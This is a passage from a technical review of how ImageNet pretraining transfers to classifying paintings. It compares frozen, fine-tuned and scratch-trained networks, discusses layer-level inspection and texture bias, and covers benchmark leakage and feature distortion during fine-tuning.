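| ResNet-50 | 86.81 → 92.95 | 71.23 → 91.30 | under 10 → 46.13 |
| VGG19 | 92.12 → 92.23 | 77.33 → 90.27 | 38.11 → 44.98 |

Frozen networks scored at most about 6 points below fine-tuned ones on material, 13 to 20 points below on type, and sometimes 40 or more points below on artist. Sabatelli and colleagues had expected material to be the easiest task, because it has the fewest labels and they considered it closest to the original ImageNet task. For VGG19, frozen features were practically as good as fine-tuned ones on material.

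The artist scores below 10% may partly reflect a final layer that failed to train well. Frozen ImageNet features from Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 reached 21% and 22% on a smaller collection from Antwerp, with 903 artists, so they evidently contain some information about who made a work. Gonthier and colleagues suspect that a single final layer may be too small to make good use of frozen features. But Sabatelli and colleagues got similar results with support vector machines and random forests, two other standard classifiers, so a more complex classifier would not necessarily have helped.

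Inception-V3 was the only network they trained from scratch, and they plot its accuracy on the validation images. Its accuracy stayed below that of the fine-tuned networks on all three tasks. On the material task, frozen features were competitive with the network trained from scratch.

### How many layers to retrain

Lecoutre and colleagues varied how many layers of a 50-layer ResNet they retrained. They froze the lower layers at their ImageNet weights and trained the upper layers, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. With both starting points, validation accuracy peaked when they retrained about 20 of the network's layers, out of 106 by their count.

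Random starting weights did slightly better than ImageNet weights when few layers were retrained, but ImageNet weights did better from about 20 layers onwards. The top ImageNet layers therefore did not help the network classify style, and may have hurt slightly, while the layers below them supplied the gain. Lecoutre and colleagues suggest the top layers are too specific to the content of photographs and may leave training stuck in a poor solution. This is the closest these studies come to random weights beating ImageNet weights in a like-for-like test, although both networks kept ImageNet weights in their lower layers.

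Lecoutre and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 20 layers to overfitting. However, in *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings*, Milani and Fraternali (2020) trained the same type of network to recognise ten saints and got the best results by freezing only the first few layers, and the worst by training only the classifier. They had 14,912 training images, less than a quarter as many as Lecoutre and colleagues, so overfitting should have been a bigger problem for them.

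This may be because Milani and Fraternali used smaller steps to update the pretrained layers than to update the new classifier. The task may also matter, since their network identified saints partly by attributes such as Jerome's lion or Mary Magdalene's ointment jar. The best number of layers to retrain on one collection does not reliably predict the best number on another.

Clip art may call for a different compromise. Lagunas and Garces (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Illustration Classification*, continued training an ImageNet-pretrained VGG19 on about 180,000 illustrations, but after several epochs the error was still not falling. Training worked when they restarted layers 1 to 10 and the three classifier layers from random weights and changed layers 11 to 16 only slightly. They reasoned that a drawn pelican has much the same shape as a photographed one but different edges, colours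 and textures. Gonthier and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping the low layers and restarting the rest.

The evidence for this recipe is weaker than the result suggests. On 23 kinds of object, a support vector machine reached 86.61% with features from the adapted network and 62.04% with the original ImageNet features. Only the adapted network had trained on illustrations, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Lagunas and Garces also did not report results for a network trained entirely from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning could have failed because of unsuitable settings or the many wrong labels in the 180,000 images.

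### How much of the gain could be tuning

*Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?* gives some idea of how much a badly tuned scratch network can inflate the apparent gain from pretraining. The paper describes a 34-layer ResNet trained from scratch to classify paintings into 26 genres. Better settings alone raised accuracy from 59.1% in the team's earlier work to 61.64%, and adding mirrored and slightly rotated copies of the paintings raised it to 63.58%. This 4.5-point improvement without pretraining is almost as large as the gain Tan and colleagues found from pretraining for genre. Chance differences between runs were much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points over five runs.

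By this standard, better tuning might have removed most of a 5-point gain but probably not one of 8 to 11 points. The scratch runs of Sabatelli and colleagues are particularly open to doubt because they used no augmentation, stopped once the validation loss had not improved for seven epochs, and have plotted curves of at most about 40 epochs. Gonthier and colleagues' scratch network needed much longer training, so the Rijksmuseum curves may overstate the benefit of pretraining.

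The Bucharest team also report that their 34-layer ResNet, trained from scratch, reached 75.58% accuracy on ten genres, compared with 74.14% for the fine-tuned AlexNet of Tan and colleagues. This does not show negative transfer, because the architectures differ and the test paintings probably do too. It suggests that a better architecture can improve accuracy as much as pretraining does. Without pretraining, the ResNet was 6.3 points more accurate than AlexNet, while pretraining on ImageNet improved AlexNet by 4.9 points.

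All the networks trained from scratch might have done better with more paintings. The Rutgers team suggest that, given enough art, training from scratch could overtake fine-tuning. They argue that the filters their scratch network learned look quite different from ImageNet's, which implies that style needs different features. Testing this would require varying the number of paintings for both fine-tuned and scratch networks, which none of these studies did.

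The Bucharest experiments cover half of that test. Their network trained from scratch reached 19.12% accuracy with at most 250 paintings per genre, 35.66% with at most 1,000, 54.61% with at most 5,000, and 61.64% with the full collection. Accuracy was still rising when the paintings ran out, so WikiArt is not large enough to show what a network trained from scratch can achieve. A pretrained network would presumably also improve with more paintings, and these figures cannot show whether the two would ever reach the same accuracy.

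In the same experiments, the team added about 11,000 ordinary photographs of cityscapes, landscapes and faces to the training paintings. This raised accuracy by 6.2 points when there were at most 250 paintings per genre, by 2.6 points at 1,000 and by only 0.03 points with the full collection. Unlike in pretraining, the photographs had genre labels and stayed in the training set throughout. As with the weighted average, the gain shrank as the number of paintings grew, but here it did not become a loss.

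Another weakness is that some of the networks may have learned to recognise artists. Lecoutre and colleagues kept the proportions of styles equal in their training and test sets, but an artist's works could appear in both. Their final network, fine-tuned with augmentation, reached 62.8% accuracy on WikiArt and 62.9% on 19,077 paintings from a separate collection, after they removed works with matching titles, artists and dates. This is good evidence that the network had learned more than the peculiarities of WikiArt, but it could still have recognised artists, since other works by the same painters could remain. Lecoutre and colleagues also did not test a network trained from scratch on the separate collection. If the training and test sets shared no artists, the accuracy of both pretrained and scratch networks would probably fall, and the gain from pretraining could become larger or smaller.

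### Training on photographs first, then on art

When a collection is small, fine-tuning on a larger art collection first can also help. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network to classify styles in RASTA, then fine-tuned it again to recognize common objects in the Paintings dataset or religious labels in IconArt. The scores below are mean average precision. For each label, one ranks the test images by the network's score and, at each image that has the label, calculates the share of images up to that point that have it. The average of these shares is the label's average precision, and the mean of that over all labels is the final score.

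| Pretraining | Use on the small dataset | Paintings | IconArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | frozen | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet, then RASTA | frozen | 52.4 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet | fine-tuned | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet, then RASTA | fine-tuned | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Low ImageNet layers, the rest from RASTA | fine-tuned | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| RASTA only | fine-tuned | 49.1 | 50.1 |

The extra training stage on RASTA added 8.2 points on IconArt but only 0.8 on Paintings, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Training on art plausibly helped more on IconArt because ImageNet lacks categories for that dataset's religious subjects.

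The fifth row supports the same conclusion. That network took only its low layers from ImageNet and learned its upper layers from RASTA. It matched the full ImageNet network on IconArt but was 5.2 points worse on Paintings. ImageNet's upper layers therefore seem to have helped with finding chairs and boats in paintings, but not with finding angels.

Networks pretrained only on RASTA scored lower after fine-tuning than frozen ImageNet features did on both datasets. Gonthier and colleagues think the most likely reason is RASTA's smaller size. The result doesn't show that photographs are better than paintings for pretraining when the number of images is equal. The table also has no network trained from scratch on Paintings or IconArt alone, so it can't be used to measure the gain from pretraining for either dataset.

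In one case, with frozen features, the extra stage of training on art from RASTA lowered the score on Paintings from 56.0 to 52.4. Learning to classify styles may have weakened features that distinguish objects, because a style label doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a dog or a boat. Fine-tuning on the objects then more than made up for the loss.

An extra stage of training on art improved frozen features considerably when the task stayed the same. Sabatelli and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the Rijksmuseum collection before using them on the Antwerp one, with classifying types and classifying artists as separate tasks. Frozen features improved by 14 to 23 points for types, helped by the roughly 15% of labels that occur in both collections. They also improved by 4 to 32 points for artists, even though no artist occurs in both.

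With fine-tuning on Antwerp, the Rijksmuseum stage added much less accuracy, 0.8 to 2.3 points for types and 0.3 to 6.4 for artists. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so several of these differences mean little on their own, but all eight are positive.

Banar, Sabatelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning with Style Transfer between the Photorealistic and Artistic Domain*, later found a case where the Rijksmuseum stage hurt performance even with fine-tuning. The task was to tell lutes, harps and violins apart in works of art, with 400 training images of each. With every type of augmentation they compared, Inception-V3 did worse after training on both ImageNet and the Rijksmuseum collection than after training on ImageNet alone. They call this negative transfer, which is right in the broad sense, but the loss came from adding the museum images. The experiment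 doesn't establish whether ImageNet itself helped, because it didn't include a network trained from scratch.

Banar and colleagues conclude that transfer between different tasks can fail even within art. The change of task cannot be the whole explanation, because Gonthier and colleagues also switched tasks, from style to religious subjects, and gained 8.2 points. How well ImageNet already suits the final task may matter more. The harp is an ImageNet category, so training on museum labels may have damaged features that were already useful for recognizing harps. ImageNet provided fewer useful features for recognizing angels, so there was less to damage.

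The choice of photographs for pretraining matters too. In *Fine-tuning Convolutional Neural Networks for fine art classification*, Cetinić, Lipić and Grgić (2018) compared pretrained networks on five tasks (artist, genre, style, period and national context). Networks pretrained to recognise scenes, or to predict the sentiment an image conveys, gave better results after fine-tuning than networks pretrained to recognise objects. Cetinić and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the original labels affects the weights. Gonthier and colleagues conclude from the same study that pretraining works better with more images and more labels. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining sets of equal size with different kinds of label.

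## Inspecting networks: which features carry over to paintings

Accuracy figures measure how much ImageNet weights help with paintings, but not which parts of the network are responsible. To find out, researchers have compared networks' layers before and after training on art. The early layers change very little, while the changes grow much larger in later layers. This fits the earlier finding that the low layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network, kept frozen, supplied about half of the gain on style classification.

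### Tools for looking inside a network

In a convolutional layer, the responses of one filter across the whole image form a channel. If a channel responds strongly to arches and weakly to everything else, researchers call it an arch detector.

One way to find out what a channel responds to is to generate an image for it. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's response. Gonthier and colleagues used 2,048 steps. This alone tends to produce patterns that look like noise, so the program also needs constraints that favour legible images. The resulting picture, called an optimised image, therefore depends partly on those constraints.

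Another way is to rank real paintings by how strongly they excite the channel and look at the top 100. Gonthier and colleagues did this before and after fine-tuning and counted the paintings in both lists. If fine-tuning had reordered their 70,000 or so training paintings at random, the lists would share 100 × 100 / 70,000 ≈ 0.14 paintings on average, so even a 10% overlap means a channel has kept some of its old function. They also calculated the entropy of the style labels in each top 100, which is 0 if all the paintings belong to one style and 1 if they are spread evenly over the styles.

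Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Channels in two networks rarely match one to one, since channel 7 in one may correspond to a mixture of several channels in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by comparing images within each network first. For every pair of images, they measure how similar the layer's responses are, which gives one table of similarities per network. CKA measures how well the two tables agree. If both networks respond similarly to a Monet and a Pissarro but differently to a Mondrian, CKA is high, whichever channels are involved. For the version that Gonthier and colleagues used,

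CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each row of *X* holds the first network's responses to one image, minus each channel's average, and *Y* holds the same for the second network. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. A high value means that the two layers arrange the images similarly, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that the layers can still differ.

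### What fine-tuning on art changed

Gonthier and colleagues applied these tools to an InceptionV1 network that they had fine-tuned to classify styles in RASTA. The early layers had hardly changed by any measure. An earlier study did find changes in the early layers of a network fine-tuned on almost monochrome drawings. Gonthier and colleagues infer that paintings are statistically closer to photographs than such drawings are.

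The middle layers showed the most recognisable changes. After fine-tuning, one channel that had responded to a flower-like structure responded to the pediments of houses. Others became detectors for blue mountains or for red and blue drapery, and one channel's top 100 paintings were filled with figures in blue dresses, such as the Virgin Mary. An arch detector changed less, shifting to larger arches but keeping 46% of its top 100 paintings. Many other channels barely changed or made no sense to a human viewer.

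The detectors that fine-tuning produces depend partly on chance. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice under each of five training settings, and the same channel came to respond to houses in one run and to flowers in another. Even runs with identical settings could produce very different detectors. A network that starts from ImageNet weights therefore seems able to develop many different features for art.

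In the late layers, the lists before and after fine-tuning overlapped least, and channels increasingly responded to paintings of one style or a few related ones. One channel responded mostly to ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese prints and paintings, and another to Western Renaissance works. Some grouping by style is expected near the output because the final layer has to separate the styles. The optimised images showed no visible sign of this grouping.

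The weights also changed much less during fine-tuning than during training from scratch. The table gives the distance between two sets of filters, averaged over the layers.

| Networks compared | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, before and after fine-tuning on RASTA | 1.26 |
| Two fine-tuned networks, same training settings | 1.23 |
| Low ImageNet layers frozen, the rest from scratch: before and after training | 6.52 |
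| Whole network from scratch, before and after training | 8.13 |

If two runs had each moved by 1.26 in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 1.78 apart (1.26 × √2). They ended only 1.23 apart, so they probably shared part of the change. The contrast between 1.26 and 8.13 is harder to interpret, because the scratch network trained for longer and started from untrained weights.

Fine-tuning on small collections moved the weights much less, by 0.14 on IconArt and 0.15 on Paintings. CKA between the original and fine-tuned networks was about 0.9 on both, compared with 0.77 for RASTA. This supports the weighted-average analogy's assumption that the pretrained weights have less influence as the collection grows.

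### The dispute over early filters

If ImageNet's early filters suit paintings, a network trained only on paintings should develop similar ones, but the evidence conflicts. First-layer filters in networks trained on ImageNet typically look like short stripes at various angles, which respond to edges, or like blobs of colour. The Rutgers team trained AlexNet from scratch to classify styles and, in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, report finding no filters for edges at particular angles except a horizontal one. Gonthier and colleagues trained InceptionV1 from scratch on much the same paintings and found the usual kind of low-level filters.

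The AlexNet may have learned too little. Gonthier and colleagues trained their from-scratch network for a long time, and extra classifiers on its middle layers gave the early layers a more direct error signal. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) argue that training on too few images or for too few epochs leaves a network with degenerate filters, which are close to zero, nearly copies of one another or still random. They collected 1.4 billion filters from 647 networks trained on 71 datasets, including medical scans and astronomical images. Filters from different kinds of image differed little in structure, and most of the differences came from degenerate layers. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that pretraining can work with any kind of image if the dataset is large and varied enough.

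This explanation applies to the AlexNet only by analogy, because Gavrikov and Keuper analysed filters of 3 × 3 pixels, whereas the Rutgers team displayed filters of 11 × 11 and 7 × 7 pixels. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that classification networks differ from one another in their first layers as well as their last, so early filters may be less universal than researchers usually assume.

The Rutgers team displayed the filter weights, while Gonthier and colleagues displayed optimised images, whose constraints could make different filters look more alike. Both teams judged the results by eye. A better test would be to train one architecture on art for several lengths of time and count the filters that respond to edges at a particular angle.

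The dispute matters less for someone choosing starting weights. Training on enough paintings might produce different early filters, but RASTA was too small to produce better ones than ImageNet's frozen low layers.

### Texture and shape

Later layers can combine edges into the outline of a cat or into a surface pattern such as fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether outline or surface pattern matters more by making the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories with 48 pictures of textures. The 1,280 resulting images included a cat covered in elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories.

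Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Gonthier and colleagues inspected.

Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Texture no longer indicated which object a picture showed, but the outlines mostly survived. A standard ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary photographs and 16.4% on the repainted images. After training on the repainted images, the same architecture reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Its share of shape answers in the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%.

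They also tested a version of the network that can only use patches 9 pixels wide. It reached 70.0% accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted images. Small patches are therefore often enough to identify an object in ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

A network that relies on texture learned from photographs could be worse at recognizing objects in paintings. A painted horse has brushstrokes where a photographed one has hair, and those brushstrokes may look more like bark or cloth. A network trained only on photographs may then misclassify the horse even when its outline is clear.

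Sensitivity to texture could be an advantage in style classification, because brushwork is a fine, repeated surface pattern that varies with the painter and the movement. Style transfer works by matching statistics of the features in a network trained on objects, so those features must contain a good deal of information about how a painting looks. This may help explain why pretraining on object labels worked well for style. However, the Rutgers team note that shrinking an image of a large canvas to a network's small input size removes much of the visible brushwork.

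Fine-tuning can also change a preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues report that starting from ImageNet weights gave better results than starting from scratch across their experiments, so they also started from ImageNet weights when they trained networks on repainted images. Those networks learned to use shape despite their initial preference for texture.

### Later tests of texture bias

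Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the claim that networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

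Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of evidence at a time. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt an object's overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts too. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. ViT is a transformer, an architecture that relates patches across the whole image, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

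| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, and a better training procedure alone removed much of that dependence. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the test probably understates how much texture matters. Even so, loose brushwork might make objects hard to recognise partly because it breaks up small contours.

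In the same tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. Burgert and colleagues did not test paintings, but networks fine-tuned on artistic styles may also depend on different features from those used by networks that recognise objects.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. When networks classified the images using all of ImageNet's categories, they identified the correct shape for only 4% and the correct texture for 21%. The usual score doesn't show this because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

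Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 clearer images, which show shape and texture separately. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old one. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, both favoured shape. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to use both shape and texture better. The new test measures which evidence a network can use when nothing contradicts it, so it does not directly refute the results from conflicting images.

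The effect of Stylized-ImageNet is also less certain than it first appeared. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background of the conflict images raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on stylised images does. Stylised training may therefore teach networks to ignore texture without making them much better at processing shape.

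Texture bias has not entirely disappeared. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, still relied mainly on texture in a test where shape and texture conflicted. Adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, favour shape more than their image encoders do, and that the wording of a prompt can shift this preference. Warnings about texture therefore apply most to older convolutional networks with basic training, the kind used in most of the controlled art experiments.

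### What the weights carry over besides visual features

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared fine-tuned ResNet-50s with ones trained from scratch. They used photographs, clip art and quick sketches from DomainNet, as well as chest X-rays, with 50,000 training images of each. They did not use DomainNet's paintings, so clip art is the closest substitute.

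Pretraining helped with all four, and most with photographs. On clip art it raised accuracy from 57.91% to 74.32%, and on X-rays by 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the condition diagnosed. Fine-tuned networks generally worked better with small training steps, and networks trained from scratch with large ones. Neyshabur and colleagues tried both step sizes, which makes the comparison fairer.

Researchers cut the images into square blocks and shuffled them to find out how much of the gain from pretraining came from reusing visual features. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the overall mix of colours. On photographs and clip art, the relative gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the networks were reusing features. On sketches, it did not shrink in this way. Pretrained networks also still trained faster when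 the blocks were tiny.

Something other than recognisable features must therefore also help. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this additional benefit to low-level image statistics, but the test does not identify which property of the weights is responsible. Another possible explanation is the scale of the starting weights, which researchers have studied using medical scans.

The length of pretraining also mattered. For sketches, final accuracy stopped improving after about 10 epochs of ImageNet pretraining, but for photographs and clip art it kept rising until about epoch 60. The later epochs probably refine features that are useful only for images that somewhat resemble photographs. Paintings seem likely to behave more like clip art than like sketches, but this experiment didn't test them.

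Neyshabur and colleagues also examined where training ends up. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of all the weights. Given two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they tested the networks in between:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ between 0 and 1

Accuracy stayed high along the path between two fine-tuned networks and sometimes rose slightly in the middle. It dropped sharply between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Fine-tuned networks therefore stay in one region of low loss, while networks trained from scratch end in separate ones. Networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as clip art and photographs, also shared a region.

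This affects which mistakes networks make. The fine-tuned network correctly classified 2,940 clip art test images that the network trained from scratch got wrong, and the reverse was true for 521 images. Two fine-tuned networks disagreed on far fewer images, about 1,200 in all. Averaging only fine-tuned networks may therefore provide less variety than including one trained from scratch, which fits Gonthier and colleagues' success with a mixed group on RASTA.

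How far a network's weights move during training is a poor guide to whether pretraining helps. On clip art, the network trained from scratch moved about four times as far from its starting weights as the fine-tuned one did. On X-rays, the fine-tuned network moved slightly further than the one trained from scratch, but pretraining raised accuracy.

CKA has similar problems. Gonthier and colleagues found higher values for paintings than Neyshabur and colleagues had found for X-rays, and concluded that paintings are closer to photographs than X-rays are. That is plausible, but the architectures differed, and Gonthier and colleagues averaged each channel over the image before calculating CKA. In Neyshabur and colleagues' results, CKA between the original and fine-tuned networks was lower for clip art than for X-rays in four of the five layers they compared. By the same reasoning, X-rays would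 be closer to photographs than clip art is.

### Whether accuracy depends on a feature

A network can contain a feature without using it to choose an answer. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape information in the deeper layers of convolutional networks, although the networks did not consistently use it to classify images. Conflict tests have a related weakness, because a preference between conflicting cues does not establish which cues a network relies on when they agree. For this reason, *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes its networks as having shifted their preference towards shape, and does not claim that they rely less on texture.

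A feature can be useful for classification even if its optimised image shows nothing a person would recognise. In the network Gonthier and colleagues trained from scratch, some of the middle and late channels whose optimised images were hard to interpret responded mainly to ukiyo-e or to Magic Realism.

To show that accuracy depends on a feature, one has to change the network and measure the effect on accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues did this with whole layers, resetting one at a time to its starting weights and leaving the others trained. Accuracy generally fell more when the reset layer was closer to the output, which suggests that these later layers had become more specialised for the new task.

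Researchers could run a similar test on single channels in art networks. After training on RASTA and then IconArt, Gonthier and colleagues' network had a detector for blue drapery that a network fine-tuned directly on IconArt lacked. The RASTA stage also improved the IconArt score, and the detector may have contributed, since blue drapery often identifies Mary. Switching off that channel and measuring the score again would test this.

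## Training on photographs and testing on paintings

If a museum has labelled photographs but no labelled paintings, it can train a classifier on the photographs, starting from ImageNet weights. The classifier then learns what dogs look like both in pretraining and from the museum's photographs, so its accuracy on paintings of dogs does not show how much each stage contributed.

### Frozen and fine-tuned weights on unseen art

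Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two contributions by limiting how much the network could learn from the source images. They used a 50-layer ResNet with supervised ImageNet weights. For each test domain in PACS and Office-Home, they either trained a linear probe or fine-tuned the whole network on the dataset's other three domains. They chose the training settings using held-out images from the training domains.

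The table gives accuracy in per cent, the relative gap between the two methods, and each test domain's distance from ImageNet.

| Test domain | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Relative gap | Distance (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photo | 97.7 | 97.4 | 0.004 | – |
| PACS art painting | 71.8 | 86.1 | −0.167 | 128 |
| PACS cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | −0.331 | 149 |
| PACS sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | −0.405 | 210 |
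| Office-Home art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 0.047 | 62 |
| Office-Home clipart | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.017 | 92 |
| Office-Home product | 77.7 | 73.9 | 0.051 | 78 |
| Office-Home real | 79.7 | 75.7 | 0.054 | 57 |

The relative gap is the probe's accuracy minus the fine-tuned accuracy, divided by the fine-tuned accuracy. For PACS art it is

(71.8 − 86.1) / 86.1 = −14.3 / 86.1 ≈ −0.166

which matches the published −0.167 apart from rounding. Fine-tuning on photographs, cartoons and sketches therefore helped a great deal with PACS paintings. On Office-Home art, fine-tuning on clip art, product images and photographs lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. DomainNet's paintings fall in between, with 41.8% for the probe and 45.9% for fine-tuning.

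### Measuring distance from ImageNet

The distances in the table are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID), a measure that researchers mostly use to judge computer-generated images. One passes two sets of images through an Inception network trained on ImageNet and records its features. For each set, one then calculates the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance is

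FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one set has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has 1 and 1, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Two sets with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero.

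The probe did relatively better on domains closer to ImageNet. The table gives distances for seven domains, and in 20 of the 21 pairs, the closer domain has the higher relative gap. The exception is Office-Home's art and product images, whose gaps are almost equal.

The pattern is strong for so few points, but much of it comes from the contrast between the two datasets, which also differ in other ways. PACS has seven categories, while Office-Home has 65. FID depends on what images show as well as how they look, so even a set of ordinary photographs would be far from ImageNet if it contained only horses and guitars. This may partly explain why PACS art is twice as far from ImageNet as Office-Home art. The features used to compute FID also come from a network trained on ImageNet, which may be insensitive to some of the properties that distinguish paintings.

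### The leakage argument

Yu and colleagues interpret the probe's success as a sign that pretraining leaked information about the test domain. A linear probe relies more on ImageNet and less on the source images than fine-tuning does, so they argue that if it does better on the test domain, the score comes mainly from the pretrained weights. The benchmark is then partly measuring how well a method preserves what the model learned from ImageNet, when it is supposed to measure how well the method generalises from its training domains.

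They also froze the first one, two or three of the ResNet's four main blocks and fine-tuned the rest. Freezing more blocks raised accuracy on Office-Home's art and real domains, DomainNet's photographs and one set of photographs from another benchmark. The probe had already beaten fine-tuning on all four, so this test adds detail but not independent support.

Removing ImageNet's labels from pretraining had a larger effect. The self-supervised method MoCo-v2 trains a network without labels by having it match altered copies of the same photograph. With MoCo-v2 weights, the probe reached only 41.5% on Office-Home art and fine-tuning 49.6%, so the probe lost its advantage. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights leak less. Another possibility is that MoCo-v2's features need more adjustment before a linear classifier can use them.

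The fine-tuned scores better show how much ImageNet's labels help. Replacing supervised weights with MoCo-v2 weights lowered the score by 11.5 points on Office-Home art, but by only 1.3 on PACS art and 0.5 on DomainNet's paintings. Office-Home has about 240 images per category, compared with roughly 1,400 in PACS and 1,700 in DomainNet. ImageNet's labels may therefore matter most when the source domains have few labelled examples of each object.

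The choice of starting weights also affected how training methods ranked. Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods by accuracy on unseen domains. The ranking for networks trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking for supervised weights and 0.58 with the ranking for MoCo-v2 weights. With only ten methods, chance could explain much of that difference. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first in every ranking.

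Leakage in this sense is not a drawback for a museum. A network that recognises painted chairs because it learned about chairs from ImageNet is as useful as one that learned from the museum's own photographs. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend using the strongest available weights when the goal is accuracy on the test images.

None of these comparisons measures the pretraining gain, because the probe and the fine-tuned network both start from pretrained weights.

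### How fine-tuning can distort features

Leakage may explain why the frozen features worked well on Office-Home, but not why further training made them worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that fine-tuning changes the features of images that resemble the source images more than those of other images, and that the final layer adjusts to the changed features and then fits the other images' features badly.

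An example with two inputs, similar to one of theirs, shows how this works. Suppose the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and the network computes

*v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the backbone's weights and *v* is the final layer. Pretraining has found ideal features, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so all that remains is to learn *v* = 2. In the source images *x*₂ is always 0, but in the target images it varies.

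A linear probe keeps *b*₁ = 1 and learns *v* = 2 from the source images, so its predictions are also correct on the target images.

Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 changes *v* and *b*₁ but not *b*₂, because *b*₂ has no effect on the source error when *x*₂ is 0. If the training steps are very small, *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its starting value of −1. The source error reaches zero when *vb*₁ = 2, and solving the two equations gives *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60. The network then fits the source images perfectly, but on target images it multiplies *x*₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because *v* only rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

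Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks trained on squared error, assuming that the target data vary in directions the source data do not cover. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, the probe's error on the target domain becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower error on the source domain, because it can correct the features there while a probe leaves them fixed.

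### A linear probe first, then fine-tuning

In the example, if fine-tuning starts from *v* = 2, the value that the probe found, the source error is already zero and nothing changes. In a real network the error would not be zero, but a better starting point for the final layer leaves less error to correct by changing the backbone. Kumar and colleagues therefore train a linear probe first, copy its weights into the final layer, and then fine-tune the whole network. The extra stage adds little computation.

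They tested this on ten pairs of source and target domains, with source training sets of about 20,000 to over a million images. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all the tests, then for DomainNet alone. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings together.

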